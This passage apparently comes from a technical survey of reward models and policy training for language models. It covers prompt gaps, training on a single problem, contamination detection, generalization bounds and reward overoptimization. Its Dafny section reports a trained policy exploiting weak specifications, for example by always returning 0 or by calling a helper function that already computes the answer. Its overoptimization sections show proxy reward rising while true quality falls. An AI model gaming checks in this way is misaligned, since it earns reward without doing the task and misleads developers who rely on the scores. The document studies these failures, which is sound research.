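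The evidence for a real paradox is weak. If ten reward models were equally useful, the most accurate one would produce the best result only a tenth of the time, so chance would usually produce a peak in the middle. The judges were also only about as accurate as the best training reward models, and no people rated the policies. If the judges shared errors with those reward models, that should have favoured the policies trained on them, which makes the result a little more surprising. A plateau like the one Malik and colleagues found is a simpler explanation. Lu and colleagues also saw a plateau when they combined ten reward models with ten initial policies.

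Wang and colleagues likewise found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poor policies, but the highest score didn't guarantee the best policy. Even with their 72-billion-parameter reward model, training raised one 8-billion-parameter policy's score by 20 points on Arena-Hard but lowered it by 21 on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey exact instructions such as a word limit. Wang and colleagues think the qualities people like in a response can conflict with such constraints.

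They also found that larger reward models handled unusual responses from the policy better. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, training became unstable after about 350 steps. Averaging the loss by response instead of by token, and squeezing the rewards into a range from −1 to 1, extended stable training to 950 steps. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these measures or a KL penalty, though this comparison used a different policy.

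Policy training was often unstable, and sometimes collapsed, when the prompts were unlike those in the reward model's training data. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the policy on a subset of the prompts used to train the reward model. They also left out mathematics prompts, because the reward model was less reliable on them than an automatic check. In an early experiment, including these prompts had lowered the policy's score on a mathematics contest by 2%.

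Reusing prompts in this way has the drawback described in the previous section. Splitting one pool of prompts between the reward model and the policy largely avoids this problem, and the policy's prompts are still similar to those used to train the reward model.

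## Testing whether gains carry over to new prompts

The prompt gap is the easiest of the three to measure because it requires neither a second reward model nor human raters. The developer saves checkpoints during training and scores each one, along with the initial policy, on a random sample of the training prompts and on held-out prompts from the same pool. Both sets need the same reward, prompt template, temperature, length limit and number of responses per prompt. Subtracting the initial policy's score from the checkpoint's score on each set gives I₁ and I₂.

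Suppose a policy trains on mathematics problems, and an automatic check finds these success rates:

| Checkpoint | Training prompts | New prompts | I₁ | I₂ | Prompt gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 30% | 28% | | | |
| After 1 pass | 50% | 47% | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| After 5 passes | 65% | 55% | 35 | 27 | 8 |
| After 20 passes | 80% | 52% | 50 | 24 | 26 |

Between the first and fifth passes, the gap between training and new prompts grows by 7 points, but the policy also improves by 8 points on new prompts, so the extra training was worthwhile. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, the policy keeps improving on the training prompts but loses 3 points on new ones. If that drop is larger than the sampling error, the last 15 passes made the policy worse on new prompts.

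The rewards that training software logs are a poor substitute for I₁. The policy answers each prompt before updating on it, so every training prompt is still new during the first pass, and the logged reward can't show a gap between trained and new prompts. In later passes, the log covers only the current batch, often sampled at a different temperature from the evaluation. The developer should instead score the policy's current responses to prompts it has already trained on.

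This test is easiest to interpret when rewards are verifiable. A program that compares final answers applies the same rule to old and new prompts, whereas a reward model may have memorised raters' choices on some of the prompts the policy trains on. If the program scores the policy lower on new prompts, the drop therefore comes from the policy, as long as the two sets are equally hard and their answer keys equally reliable.

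### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case of prompt reuse in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues of the previous section.) In each run, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single problem. Each step used 128 copies of the problem, with eight responses to each. Training on the best problem, from geometry, raised accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same accuracy.

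The team looked most closely at an algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail, which produced a similar gain. The answer key gives 12.8, although the exact value is closer to 12.7. Before training, 6.3% of the model's answers were 12.8 and 57.8% were 12.7 or 12.70. Training accuracy approached 100% before step 100, a gain of about 94 points, compared with about 38 points on MATH500. The 56-point difference isn't strictly a prompt gap, because MATH500 comes from a different pool. But it shows that a large gap may matter little. Part of the difference comes from learning to give the answer key's imprecise figure, which is no use on any other problem, and the gain on MATH500 is still very large.

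The policy kept improving on new problems after it had mastered its only training problem. Training on the sail problem raised the average score on six mathematics tests by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Training on the geometry problem raised it by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. After about 1,400 steps, the responses to the sail problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, but at step 1,860 the model still solved 74% of MATH500 with readable reasoning.

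The reward checks only the final answer, so the training score stayed high while the text deteriorated badly. A developer who tracked only I₁ and I₂ would have missed this, so it is worth reading some of the responses too.

The group-relative method gives no training signal when every response is right, but the policy could keep learning because the training objective also included a small bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in the choice of each token. Without this bonus, Wang and colleagues saw only limited improvement after about step 150. The bonus may also have caused the gibberish, because it encourages unpredictable text and the reward does not penalise such text as long as the final answer is correct.

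### Repeating a larger set

Tan and colleagues tested repetition more systematically. They fixed the total number of training problems, counting repeats, and varied how many were distinct. With a total of 50,000, for example, 25 repeats would leave 2,000 distinct problems and 100 repeats would leave 500. Every subset had the same mix of difficulty, and training always went from easy problems to hard ones. Accuracy on held-out problems did not fall significantly with up to 25 repeats, but the models clearly overfit at 100.

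Since the total was fixed, this result compares repeated problems with fresh ones for the same amount of training. A policy trained on 100 repeats did worse than one trained on more varied problems, but it may still have been better than the initial policy.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Max Tan, who was not part of the team above, found a gap after only 13 passes. The task was to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that each program meets its formal specification. A program earned 1 if the proof succeeded, 0.1 if the program only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 tasks and held out 265.

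| Point in the run | Training reward | Held-out reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 0.022 |
| Best held-out result (step 430, 11.3 passes) | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| End of the run (step 500, 13.2 passes) | 0.752 | 0.539 |

Max Tan reads the last row as a sign of overfitting. The fall in held-out reward is weak evidence for that, since 0.042 is only about 11 tasks out of 265, and the peak was the highest of about 100 evaluations. The final gap of 0.21 between training and held-out reward is more convincing, but it relies on training rewards logged from batches of only 16 tasks. If the training reward of 0.752 comes from a single batch, and average rewards vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4, its margin of error is about 0.2.

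The held-out gain overstated the policy's improvement. Max Tan read the responses to five held-out tasks and found that many exploited weak specifications. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another task came with a helper function that already computed the answer, and the policy called it. These tricks worked on new tasks as well as old ones, so the prompt gap could not reveal them.

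Max Tan then used a language model to filter out tasks with weak specifications and trained again on 919 tasks from a wider range of sources. Held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120 and then fell to 0.097 at step 150. Over the same 30 steps the training reward fell from 0.197 to 0.090. The gap at the end was close to zero, but only because the policy had become worse on both sets. (The second run also used a different output format, so the two runs differ in more than the quality of the specifications.)

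Umapathi (2026), in *Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026*, built a model with 2 billion parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about ten-minute videos filmed from the wearer's point of view. Supervised training on a larger system's answers raised held-out accuracy from 27.1% to 81.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with a reward for the correct option, then gave no reproducible gain on held-out questions. Umapathi suspects that any rise in reward was memorisation, because the prompts had already been used in supervised training. Only about 25 videos were both unseen and similar to the test. The held-out set had just 70 videos, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed.

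Reusing prompts in this way also distorts the measurement. Supervised training has already raised the initial policy's score on those prompts, so subtracting that score leaves any memorisation from before reinforcement learning out of the measured gain. A developer can avoid this by keeping the reinforcement learning prompts out of supervised training. If that isn't possible, measuring gains on both sets of prompts from the model's score before supervised training would at least show how much the two stages together favour the old prompts.

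### Why the results differ

Policies tolerate so much repetition partly because only the prompts repeat, while the policy writes new responses on every pass. Ordinary training on fixed text tolerates less repetition. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with an added table that stores a separate representation for each short sequence of tokens. When the training text repeated, the training loss dropped sharply while the loss on new text stopped improving or got worse. Each repetition made the continuation in the data more likely and the others less likely. The gap between the two losses was much smaller in models without the table. Yu and colleagues also replayed mathematics problems with their reference answers as a stand-in for reinforcement learning and found a gap of about 0.5 nats per token. Because that experiment trained the model to predict fixed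 answers, it suggests what reinforcement learning avoids by using new responses, but it doesn't show how reinforcement learning itself behaves.

Another protection against overfitting is that a problem stops contributing to training once it is solved, whereas training on fixed text keeps raising the probability of that text until it reaches 1. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues could draw more than a million responses to one easy problem without harming test results. But a larger set usually includes problems that the policy can solve only by luck, and with enough passes the policy can memorise those answers one by one (see the earlier discussion of bits per prompt).

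The two models also started from different levels of ability. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could already carry out the main steps of the sail problem, and it could improve a lot by applying its existing skills more reliably. The Dafny model earned almost no reward at first, and its easiest way to improve was to find short programs that satisfied weak specifications. Some of those programs were probably specific to individual tasks, though the published results don't separate them from tricks that worked across tasks.

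So no single limit on the number of passes suits every dataset. Twenty-five repeats were safe for Tan and colleagues' mathematics problems, but a developer with a few hundred tasks of uneven quality should expect overfitting sooner. The number of distinct problems the policy does not yet solve reliably is probably a better guide than the number of passes.

Results are less consistent when the new prompts are of a different kind from those used in training. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved scores on four other mathematics tests but barely helped with code or science questions, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. But when Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics in *Where and What to Reward?*, its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. This base model had not learned to follow instructions,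 which may have left more room for general improvement. Neither result bears directly on the prompt gap.

### Format, pretraining and uninformative rewards

A gain on new prompts shows that the policy didn't just memorise its training problems, but the policy may not be reasoning any better. The initial policy may have known how to solve the problems but failed to present its answers properly. Wang and colleagues print one response from the initial policy that repeats the word "Highlight" and never reaches an answer. They report that fixing the format may account for most of the gain from some single training problems, and for a large part of the gain from the full set. Training on the sail problem brought an improvement beyond the format fix.

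The share of a gain that comes from better formatting depends heavily on the initial policy. Yin and colleagues sorted the MATH500 errors of Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 71.6% before training on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers and 79.8% after. The share of responses with correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer fell from 1.8% to 0.6%, and the share with errors in reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. Format accounted for only 1.2 of the 8.2 points gained. A developer can check for this effect by sorting errors in the same way, or by teaching the initial policy the expected format before measuring any improvement.

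Another check is to take away the information in the reward and see how much of the gain remains. Wang and colleagues did this with the sail problem, and reported the best MATH500 score from each run:

| Training signal | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (all training terms switched off) | 39.8% |
| Entropy bonus only | 63.4% |
| Reward for 12.8, no entropy bonus or other terms | 71.8% |
| Reward for 12.8, all terms | 74.8% |
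| Reward for 12.7, all terms | 73.4% |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| Reward for 929725, an answer the model almost never gives | 64.4% |

The first row should equal the untrained model's 36.0%, because nothing was training the model. The extra 3.8 points probably come from picking the best of many slightly noisy evaluations, and the other rows may be inflated similarly.

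The entropy bonus alone produced a gain of 27 points without any information about right and wrong answers. Perhaps it broke up repetitive responses like the one above. The run with the unreachable answer did about as well. Its responses almost never earned a reward, so most of its gain also came from the entropy bonus. Most of the improvement on MATH500 therefore didn't require a correct reward.

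The correct reward still added roughly 10 points to what the entropy bonus achieved, and rewarding the wrong answer, 4, gave a lower score than giving no reward. The correct reward reached 71.8% without the entropy bonus, so their contributions overlap and the gain cannot be divided neatly between them.

As a further control, the developer can rerun training with the same prompts and settings but score each response by a coin toss. Since the toss is unrelated to the response, the reward has zero average effect on the update under a basic policy gradient. Any remaining gain must come from other parts of the training procedure, such as the entropy bonus, the way the algorithm limits large updates, or the choice of the best checkpoint. Only the gain beyond this control is evidence that the policy learned from correct answers.

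A prompt that is new to reinforcement learning may still have appeared in the model's pretraining data. If that data included MATH500 problems and their solutions, reinforcement learning might raise the model's score by making it better at recalling them. With one training problem, Wang and colleagues raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only from 40.8% to 45.8%, a much smaller gain than Qwen's. The difference could arise because Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems, but also because it included more mathematics in general, or because the Llama model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, had fewer formatting problems to fix.

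Problems written after pretraining ended provide a better test. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 new problems each year. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with models from the same Qwen2.5 generation. They consider the 2025 problems too recent to be in the pretraining data, but not the 2024 problems. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,209 problems, its score rose from 12.1% to 25.8% on the 2024 contest and from 6.7% to 14.6% on the 2025 contest. Both scores roughly doubled, so recall of old problems is unlikely to explain the whole gain, although 30 problems per contest are too few for a precise comparison.

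### What is known for learned rewards

There is much less direct evidence about the prompt gap under a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports nearly identical results on training and test prompts. Most other studies report results only on new prompts.

A policy can improve on new prompts even after many passes over a few thousand training prompts. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 chat prompts for 15 passes, with one response per prompt in each pass, an 8-billion-parameter reward model and no KL penalty. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses to open-ended requests, the policy's win rate rose from 4.3% to 61.2%. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as much as when the training used mathematics problems and an automatic check.

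These numbers don't reveal the size of the prompt gap, because the benchmarks used different prompts and a different judge from training.

The results also don't show how many prompts are enough. The win rate was 34.8% with 1,000 prompts, 46.4% with 3,000 and 61.2% with 5,000. But Yin and colleagues kept the number of passes at 15, so the two larger sets also received two and four times as many training iterations as the smallest. Mathematics accuracy was already 76.4% with 1,000 prompts. To find out whether variety or the amount of training raised the win rate, a developer could give the smallest set as many iterations as the largest, as Tan and colleagues did for verifiable rewards.

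The one-problem result also may not carry over to learned rewards. Under an automatic check, a solved problem stops contributing to training, but a reward model almost always gives different responses slightly different scores. The group-relative method updates the policy on those differences even when all the responses are good. If it also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, tiny differences can produce full-sized updates. A policy could therefore keep adapting to quirks in the reward model's scores for a particular prompt long after its responses had become good enough.

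### Detecting which prompts a model trained on

A developer knows which prompts its own training used, but may have started from another company's model. If that company used the "new" prompts for reinforcement learning, the initial policy's score on them is already inflated, which may leave little improvement to measure. Outsiders who compare published models face the same problem with public benchmarks.

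The usual methods for detecting training text look for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability. They work on pretraining and supervised fine-tuning because both directly raise the probability of the training text. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check raises the probability of the policy's own successful responses, which may look nothing like the reference solution. Tao and colleagues applied several likelihood methods to the model's own responses instead, but the methods did little better than guessing.

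Their alternative, Self-Critique, tests whether the model is stuck on one way of solving a problem:

1. The model answers the problem, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. The tester shows the model this answer and asks for a different solution.
3. For each response, the tester records the entropy at every token. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely.
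4. The score is the cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences, multiplied by the length of the shorter response divided by the length of the longer one.

A high score suggests that the problem was in the training set, because the model followed the same path again despite being instructed to take a different one. The second response is necessary because reinforcement learning also makes models more certain on problems they haven't seen. The length factor lowers the score when the responses differ greatly in length, so the score can't exceed 0.5 if one response is half as long as the other.

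To test the method, Tao and colleagues added half the problems from each year's AIME to a training set of about 46,000 mathematics problems. They also tested it on logic puzzles. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen new one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Self-Critique improved on the other methods by up to 30%. But the AIME tests are small. With 15 training problems and 15 new ones, the AUC of a detector that guesses has a standard error of about 0.11, so even 0.7 could be luck. A problem with only one natural solution might also get a high score without being in the training set.

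Later work supports the claim that likelihood can miss this kind of training. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with an automatic check that ignored the reference solution. The models' behaviour on the training problems changed, but likelihood-based detection didn't improve. *LaRA* (2026) looks for signs of training in a model's internal representations, layer by layer, which requires access to the model's weights. Its test set includes 30 known training problems for each of three openly released models.

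Even a perfect detector would not measure overfitting, because a model may solve a training problem in a recognisable way and still do equally well on new problems. Detection is most useful for cleaning the held-out set before measuring the prompt gap.

### What generalization bounds guarantee

Theory can also provide a mathematical limit on how much worse a policy can do on new prompts. Most such limits are useless for language models because they grow with the number of parameters and guarantee only that accuracy is above some negative number. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, from July 2026, obtains useful limits for a model with 4 billion parameters. It uses the PAC-Bayes framework, in which the guarantee depends on how well the trained model fits an expectation set before training, in this case that the update will have a short description.

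A policy's responses are random, and their distribution changes with the policy, which makes standard proofs hard to apply. The researchers therefore start by drawing all the random numbers in advance. At each position, they add a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution to each possible token's score (its log-probability divided by the temperature) and pick the token with the highest total. This gives every token exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. With the random numbers fixed, the response depends only on the prompt and the model.

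Next comes a counting argument. Take one model, chosen before anyone looks at the data, and test it on m independent prompts with rewards between 0 and 1. The probability that its average reward on those prompts exceeds its true average by more than ε is at most exp(−2mε²). A trained model is not chosen in advance, because training picks the update that does well on these very prompts. But if the update can be written in C bits, there are at most 2^C possible updates. Allowing each of them a failure probability of δ / 2^C keeps the total below δ, and solving for ε gives

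ε = √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)]

The published bound adds a small term because C isn't fixed in advance, and multiplies the result by 1 + 1/√n, where n is the number of responses per prompt. With 500,000 prompts, 64 responses to each, an update of 1,400 bytes and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 10 percentage points, and it would double if the update were four times as large.

In *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), Bridgewater AIA Labs puts the usable adapter size at a few kilobytes, less than 1/500 the size of the smallest standard LoRA adapter for this model, so the last step is compression. The team first trains a teacher that has a normal adapter, using reinforcement learning. It then trains a student that has a tiny adapter to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own responses, which works better than training the tiny adapter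 directly with reinforcement learning. Finally, the team rounds each of the tiny adapter's parameters to one of five values.

The result is a guaranteed minimum for the student's accuracy on new prompts, with 95% confidence. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, this minimum was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's accuracy on the training prompts and 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy. The student's accuracy was 84% to 97% of the teacher's.

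The guarantee covers the compressed student, not the teacher, which could have memorised far more. It also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. The database task has 2.5 million queries but only 16,583 databases, or about 150 queries for each, so its guarantee is best read as covering new queries about those same databases. The guarantee also applies only to the reward used in training. If the policy had learned to exploit weak specifications like those in the first Dafny run, the guaranteed reward would have included reward earned through those exploits.

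The same formula applies to the 13-parameter update described earlier, which is 26 bytes and was trained on 7,500 problems. With 64 responses per problem, the penalty would be about 12 points if the developer had fixed the method of encoding the update in advance. If the model's training accuracy matched the 91% it reached on separate problems, the guarantee would be about 79%, just above the 76% it started from, so even an update this small needs many prompts for a useful guarantee.

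A held-out set usually gives a tighter guarantee for less work. With 4,096 new prompts that did not influence any choice, the basic inequality shows at the same 95% confidence that true accuracy is at most about 2 points below measured accuracy, and no compression is needed. But the PAC-Bayes bound lets the developer train on every prompt, and it holds no matter how the developer chose the model, even if they tried several learning rates and kept the one with the highest training reward. It also explains why a small update that works on hundreds of thousands of prompts must have learned something general.

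*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, from January 2026, uses stability to prove a bound on the difference between a policy's training and test results. A training method is stable if replacing one training prompt barely changes how well the resulting policy does on any prompt. A stable method can't depend much on any single training prompt, so its training and test results must be close. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts would roughly halve it.

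This result needs stronger assumptions. The true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the training prompts must cover almost all the features that new prompts will have. The bound also assumes that training uses the true reward, so it doesn't account for errors in a learned reward model. The experiments are small simulations and don't produce a guarantee for any actual language model.

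The theorem also predicts that more optimization steps make the policy more stable, which conflicts with the overfitting that Tan and colleagues saw after 100 repeats. The theorem's assumptions probably explain the conflict, because a policy limited to a few shared features has little capacity to memorise individual answers. For ordinary stochastic updates, the proof also needs about n⁴ steps for n prompts to make the error from unfinished training as small as the error from limited prompts. With 1,000 prompts, that is a trillion steps, which is unrealistic.

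## Testing whether gains survive a second reward model

A policy's improvement on new prompts may still come from quirks of the reward model that trained it. The reward-sample gap measures how much of the improvement disappears when a second reward model scores the same responses.

### The split-half test

The developer divides the comparisons in half by prompt and trains reward model A on one half and reward model B on the other, with the same starting model and settings. The policy then trains against A alone. At each saved checkpoint, the policy answers a set of held-out prompts, and both reward models score the responses. The developer subtracts the initial policy's scores, puts the results on a common scale, and plots the two curves against the square root of the KL divergence.

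The numbers below are invented. The fourth row is the policy from the second section's worked example.

| KL (nats) | √KL | Lead under A (Elo) | Lead under B (Elo) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41 | 40 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 81 | 78 | 3 |
| 16 | 4 | 161 | 130 | 31 |
| 36 | 6 | 241 | 156 | 85 |
| 64 | 8 | 310 | 149 | 161 |

Between the third and fourth rows, the policy's score rises 80 points under A and 26 under B, so only about a third of the apparent gain carries over. In the last row, B's score falls. If the fall is larger than the sampling error, the extra training has made the policy worse by B's measure.

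The square root makes the early part of the plot nearly straight. Bai and colleagues saw this in all their runs and explained that while the policy has changed only a little, the average reward grows in proportion to the change, but the KL divergence grows in proportion to the square of the change. For example, the policy from the first section starts by writing responses A and B (with scores of 1.5 and 0.5) equally often. Moving to 60% A raises the average reward by 0.1, with a KL divergence of 0.020 nats. Moving to 70% raises the reward by 0.2, with a KL divergence of 0.082 nats, about four times as much. The square roots are 0.14 and 0.29, so √KL roughly doubles when the reward gain doubles. The straight line makes it easy to see where B's curve starts to bend.

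The developer can put the two reward models on a common scale by multiplying each model's scores by a constant. To choose each constant, the developer uses comparisons that neither model has trained on and fits the predicted probabilities to the raters' choices.

Bai and colleagues ran the test in 2022 with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, policies of all seven sizes trained against the 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes then scored every policy, which gives 49 pairings per set. The training and test models' scores agreed closely at first, but later the training model gave higher scores. In the run they describe in most detail, this happened after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust, while policies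 trained against small ones ended with low scores from the 52-billion-parameter test model.

Two details limit what we can conclude about current models from these runs. The responses could be at most 32 tokens long, about two sentences, so the policy had almost no room to exploit a preference for length. Bai and colleagues also found that larger test models gave steeper curves, and took this as a sign that those models distinguish good policies from bad ones more reliably. They may be right, but they corrected only for differences in the models' average scores, so some of the steepness could come from larger models having a wider spread of scores.

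### A cheaper version with best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling avoids training a policy, the step of the test that takes the most compute. The developer samples n responses to each held-out prompt, selects the one that reward model A scores highest, and tracks how reward model B scores that response as n increases.

The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank all the responses that the initial policy might write from worst to best according to A, and let u be the share of them that a given response beats. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all rank lower. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

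KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

if there are no ties. Best-of-16 has moved 1.8 nats from the initial policy and best-of-256 has moved 4.5. Even best-of-60,000 has moved only 10, so this version can't reach the distances that a long reinforcement learning run covers.

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, trained pairs of reward models, A and B, on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and drew up to n = 256 responses to each of 100 held-out prompts. With ordinary reward models of 3 billion parameters, the gap between A and B grew steadily with n. The gap was much smaller with their own design, in which a language model rates each response on a fixed list of features, such as readability and factuality, and the comparisons are used only to set each feature's weight. This design has only 14 numbers to fit, so chance patterns in one sample have little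 effect on it. Swapping the roles of A and B made no difference.

A small gap alone doesn't show that a reward model is good, because two models that gave every response the same score would have no gap. A and B also rely on the same language model's ratings, so they share any mistakes in those ratings. Go and colleagues therefore asked a different model, Claude, to compare each best-of-16 choice with a random response from the same 16. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, Claude preferred the 14-number model's choices 74% of the time and those of an ordinary reward model of the same size 59% of the time. On a second dataset, SHP, the figures were 58% and 56%, too close to distinguish the two models.

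Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, repeated the test with features that a language model had proposed automatically. On SHP, the model with 5 features had the smallest gap between A and B. It was also the least accurate on held-out comparisons, at 61.9% against 67.9% for a model with 50 features. Yet GPT-4 Turbo preferred its choices to random responses 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the 50-feature model, so the split-half test gave a better warning than held-out accuracy. They suspect that the comparisons in SHP vary so much that models with more features fit the noise. On Anthropic's data, the win rates were about the same for any number of features.

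### A gold reward model in place of people

B's scores are noisy and may share A's errors, so neither test shows how far true quality has risen or fallen. In 2022, Gao and colleagues addressed this by replacing the human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treating its scores as true quality. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty. Because the gold model can score any response at almost no cost, they could track true quality well past its peak.

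In every case the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for √KL and R for the gain in gold score, they found that two formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α determines the early gain, and β determines the losses that build up with distance. Gao and colleagues fitted both separately for each method and proxy. They found the formulas by trial and error, but the first one, chosen using data up to best-of-1000, or 6 nats, then predicted the results up to best-of-60,000. The second formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

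The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α / (2β), with a peak gain of α² / (4β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β. Setting it to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1, so

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a peak gain of βd

The coefficients in this example are invented. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, best-of-n reaches its peak gain of 1.0 at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws. With α = 0.48 and β = 0.16, reinforcement learning reaches its peak gain of 1.18 at d = e² ≈ 7.4, or about 55 nats.

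The formulas also imply how much a developer loses by missing the peak, and these percentages are the same for any coefficients:

| Distance d, relative to the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 75% | 85% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| One and a half times | 75% | 89% |
| Twice | 0% | 61% |

So reinforcement learning has a broad peak, but its location is hard to predict because it depends exponentially on α/β. If the true α in the example were 10% higher, at 0.528 instead of 0.48, the peak would move from 55 nats to 99. For best-of-n, the same 10% change would move the peak only from 6.25 nats to 7.6.

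The examples imitate a real finding that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. The KL of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, whereas in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that KL comes from changes unrelated to the reward, such as a drift towards different but equally good wording, so KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

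The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment and can make mistakes, such as scoring the pothole answer above the sponge.

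Performance can also peak and then decline when it is measured by an automatic check. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to choose among answers to school mathematics problems, and accuracy first rose with the number of draws and then fell. They also prove that no method of choosing responses can entirely avoid the damage from reward model errors. The second section's reward model has a typical error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their bound implies that, in the worst case, any method that relies on a reward model with that error will fall at least 0.11 short of some policy that is no further from the initial policy than best-of-1000 is.

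### Comparisons, model size and the KL penalty

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them gained little. Gao and colleagues wondered whether the small datasets simply gave the models too few training steps, so they compared more passes with more data:

| Comparisons | Passes | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 |
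| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 |

Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one barely improved the loss and didn't change the gold score after optimization. Training on four times as many comparisons improved both substantially.

Training a reward model on the same comparisons more than once can make it worse. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a catastrophic collapse in reward model performance on a second pass, which it attributes to memorisation. Cohere instead made a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, followed by a second stage on 350,000 better ones. Other developers have trained for two passes without harm, as an earlier section described, but extra passes don't appear to be a substitute for extra comparisons.

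Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and a smaller β. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, so nearly all the benefit of a larger proxy came from a slower decline in gold score later on. Gao and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer comparisons before they learned anything, but the threshold was about 2,000 comparisons for all sizes. They say this contradicts other internal OpenAI results and may be peculiar to their setup.

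Policy size made little difference to overoptimization, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

At a given KL, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores than runs without one, so the gap between the two scores was larger. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that these results could depend heavily on their training settings.

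These results all come from GPT-3 models and one gold model whose labels contained no noise, so they are best treated as a starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients changed regularly with the size of the reward model, but they found no equally clean rule for the number of comparisons.

### Selection on noise

Part of the gap between proxy and gold arises even when a reward model has no systematic flaw. As the second section noted, independent, normally distributed noise opens a gap between proxy and true reward but never makes true reward fall. Following a taxonomy of Goodhart's law by Manheim and Garrabrant, Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart. A response with a very high proxy score probably has both high quality and lucky noise, and the luck is worth nothing to the user. If X is the true quality and Z is the noise, both with a mean of zero, the expected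 quality of a response with a proxy score of s is

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Suppose the noise and true quality each have a variance of 1. The ratio is then one half, so half of any proxy gain is real. The table shows average gains in standard deviations of true quality.

| Method | Proxy gain | True gain | Gain with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
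| Best-of-1000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

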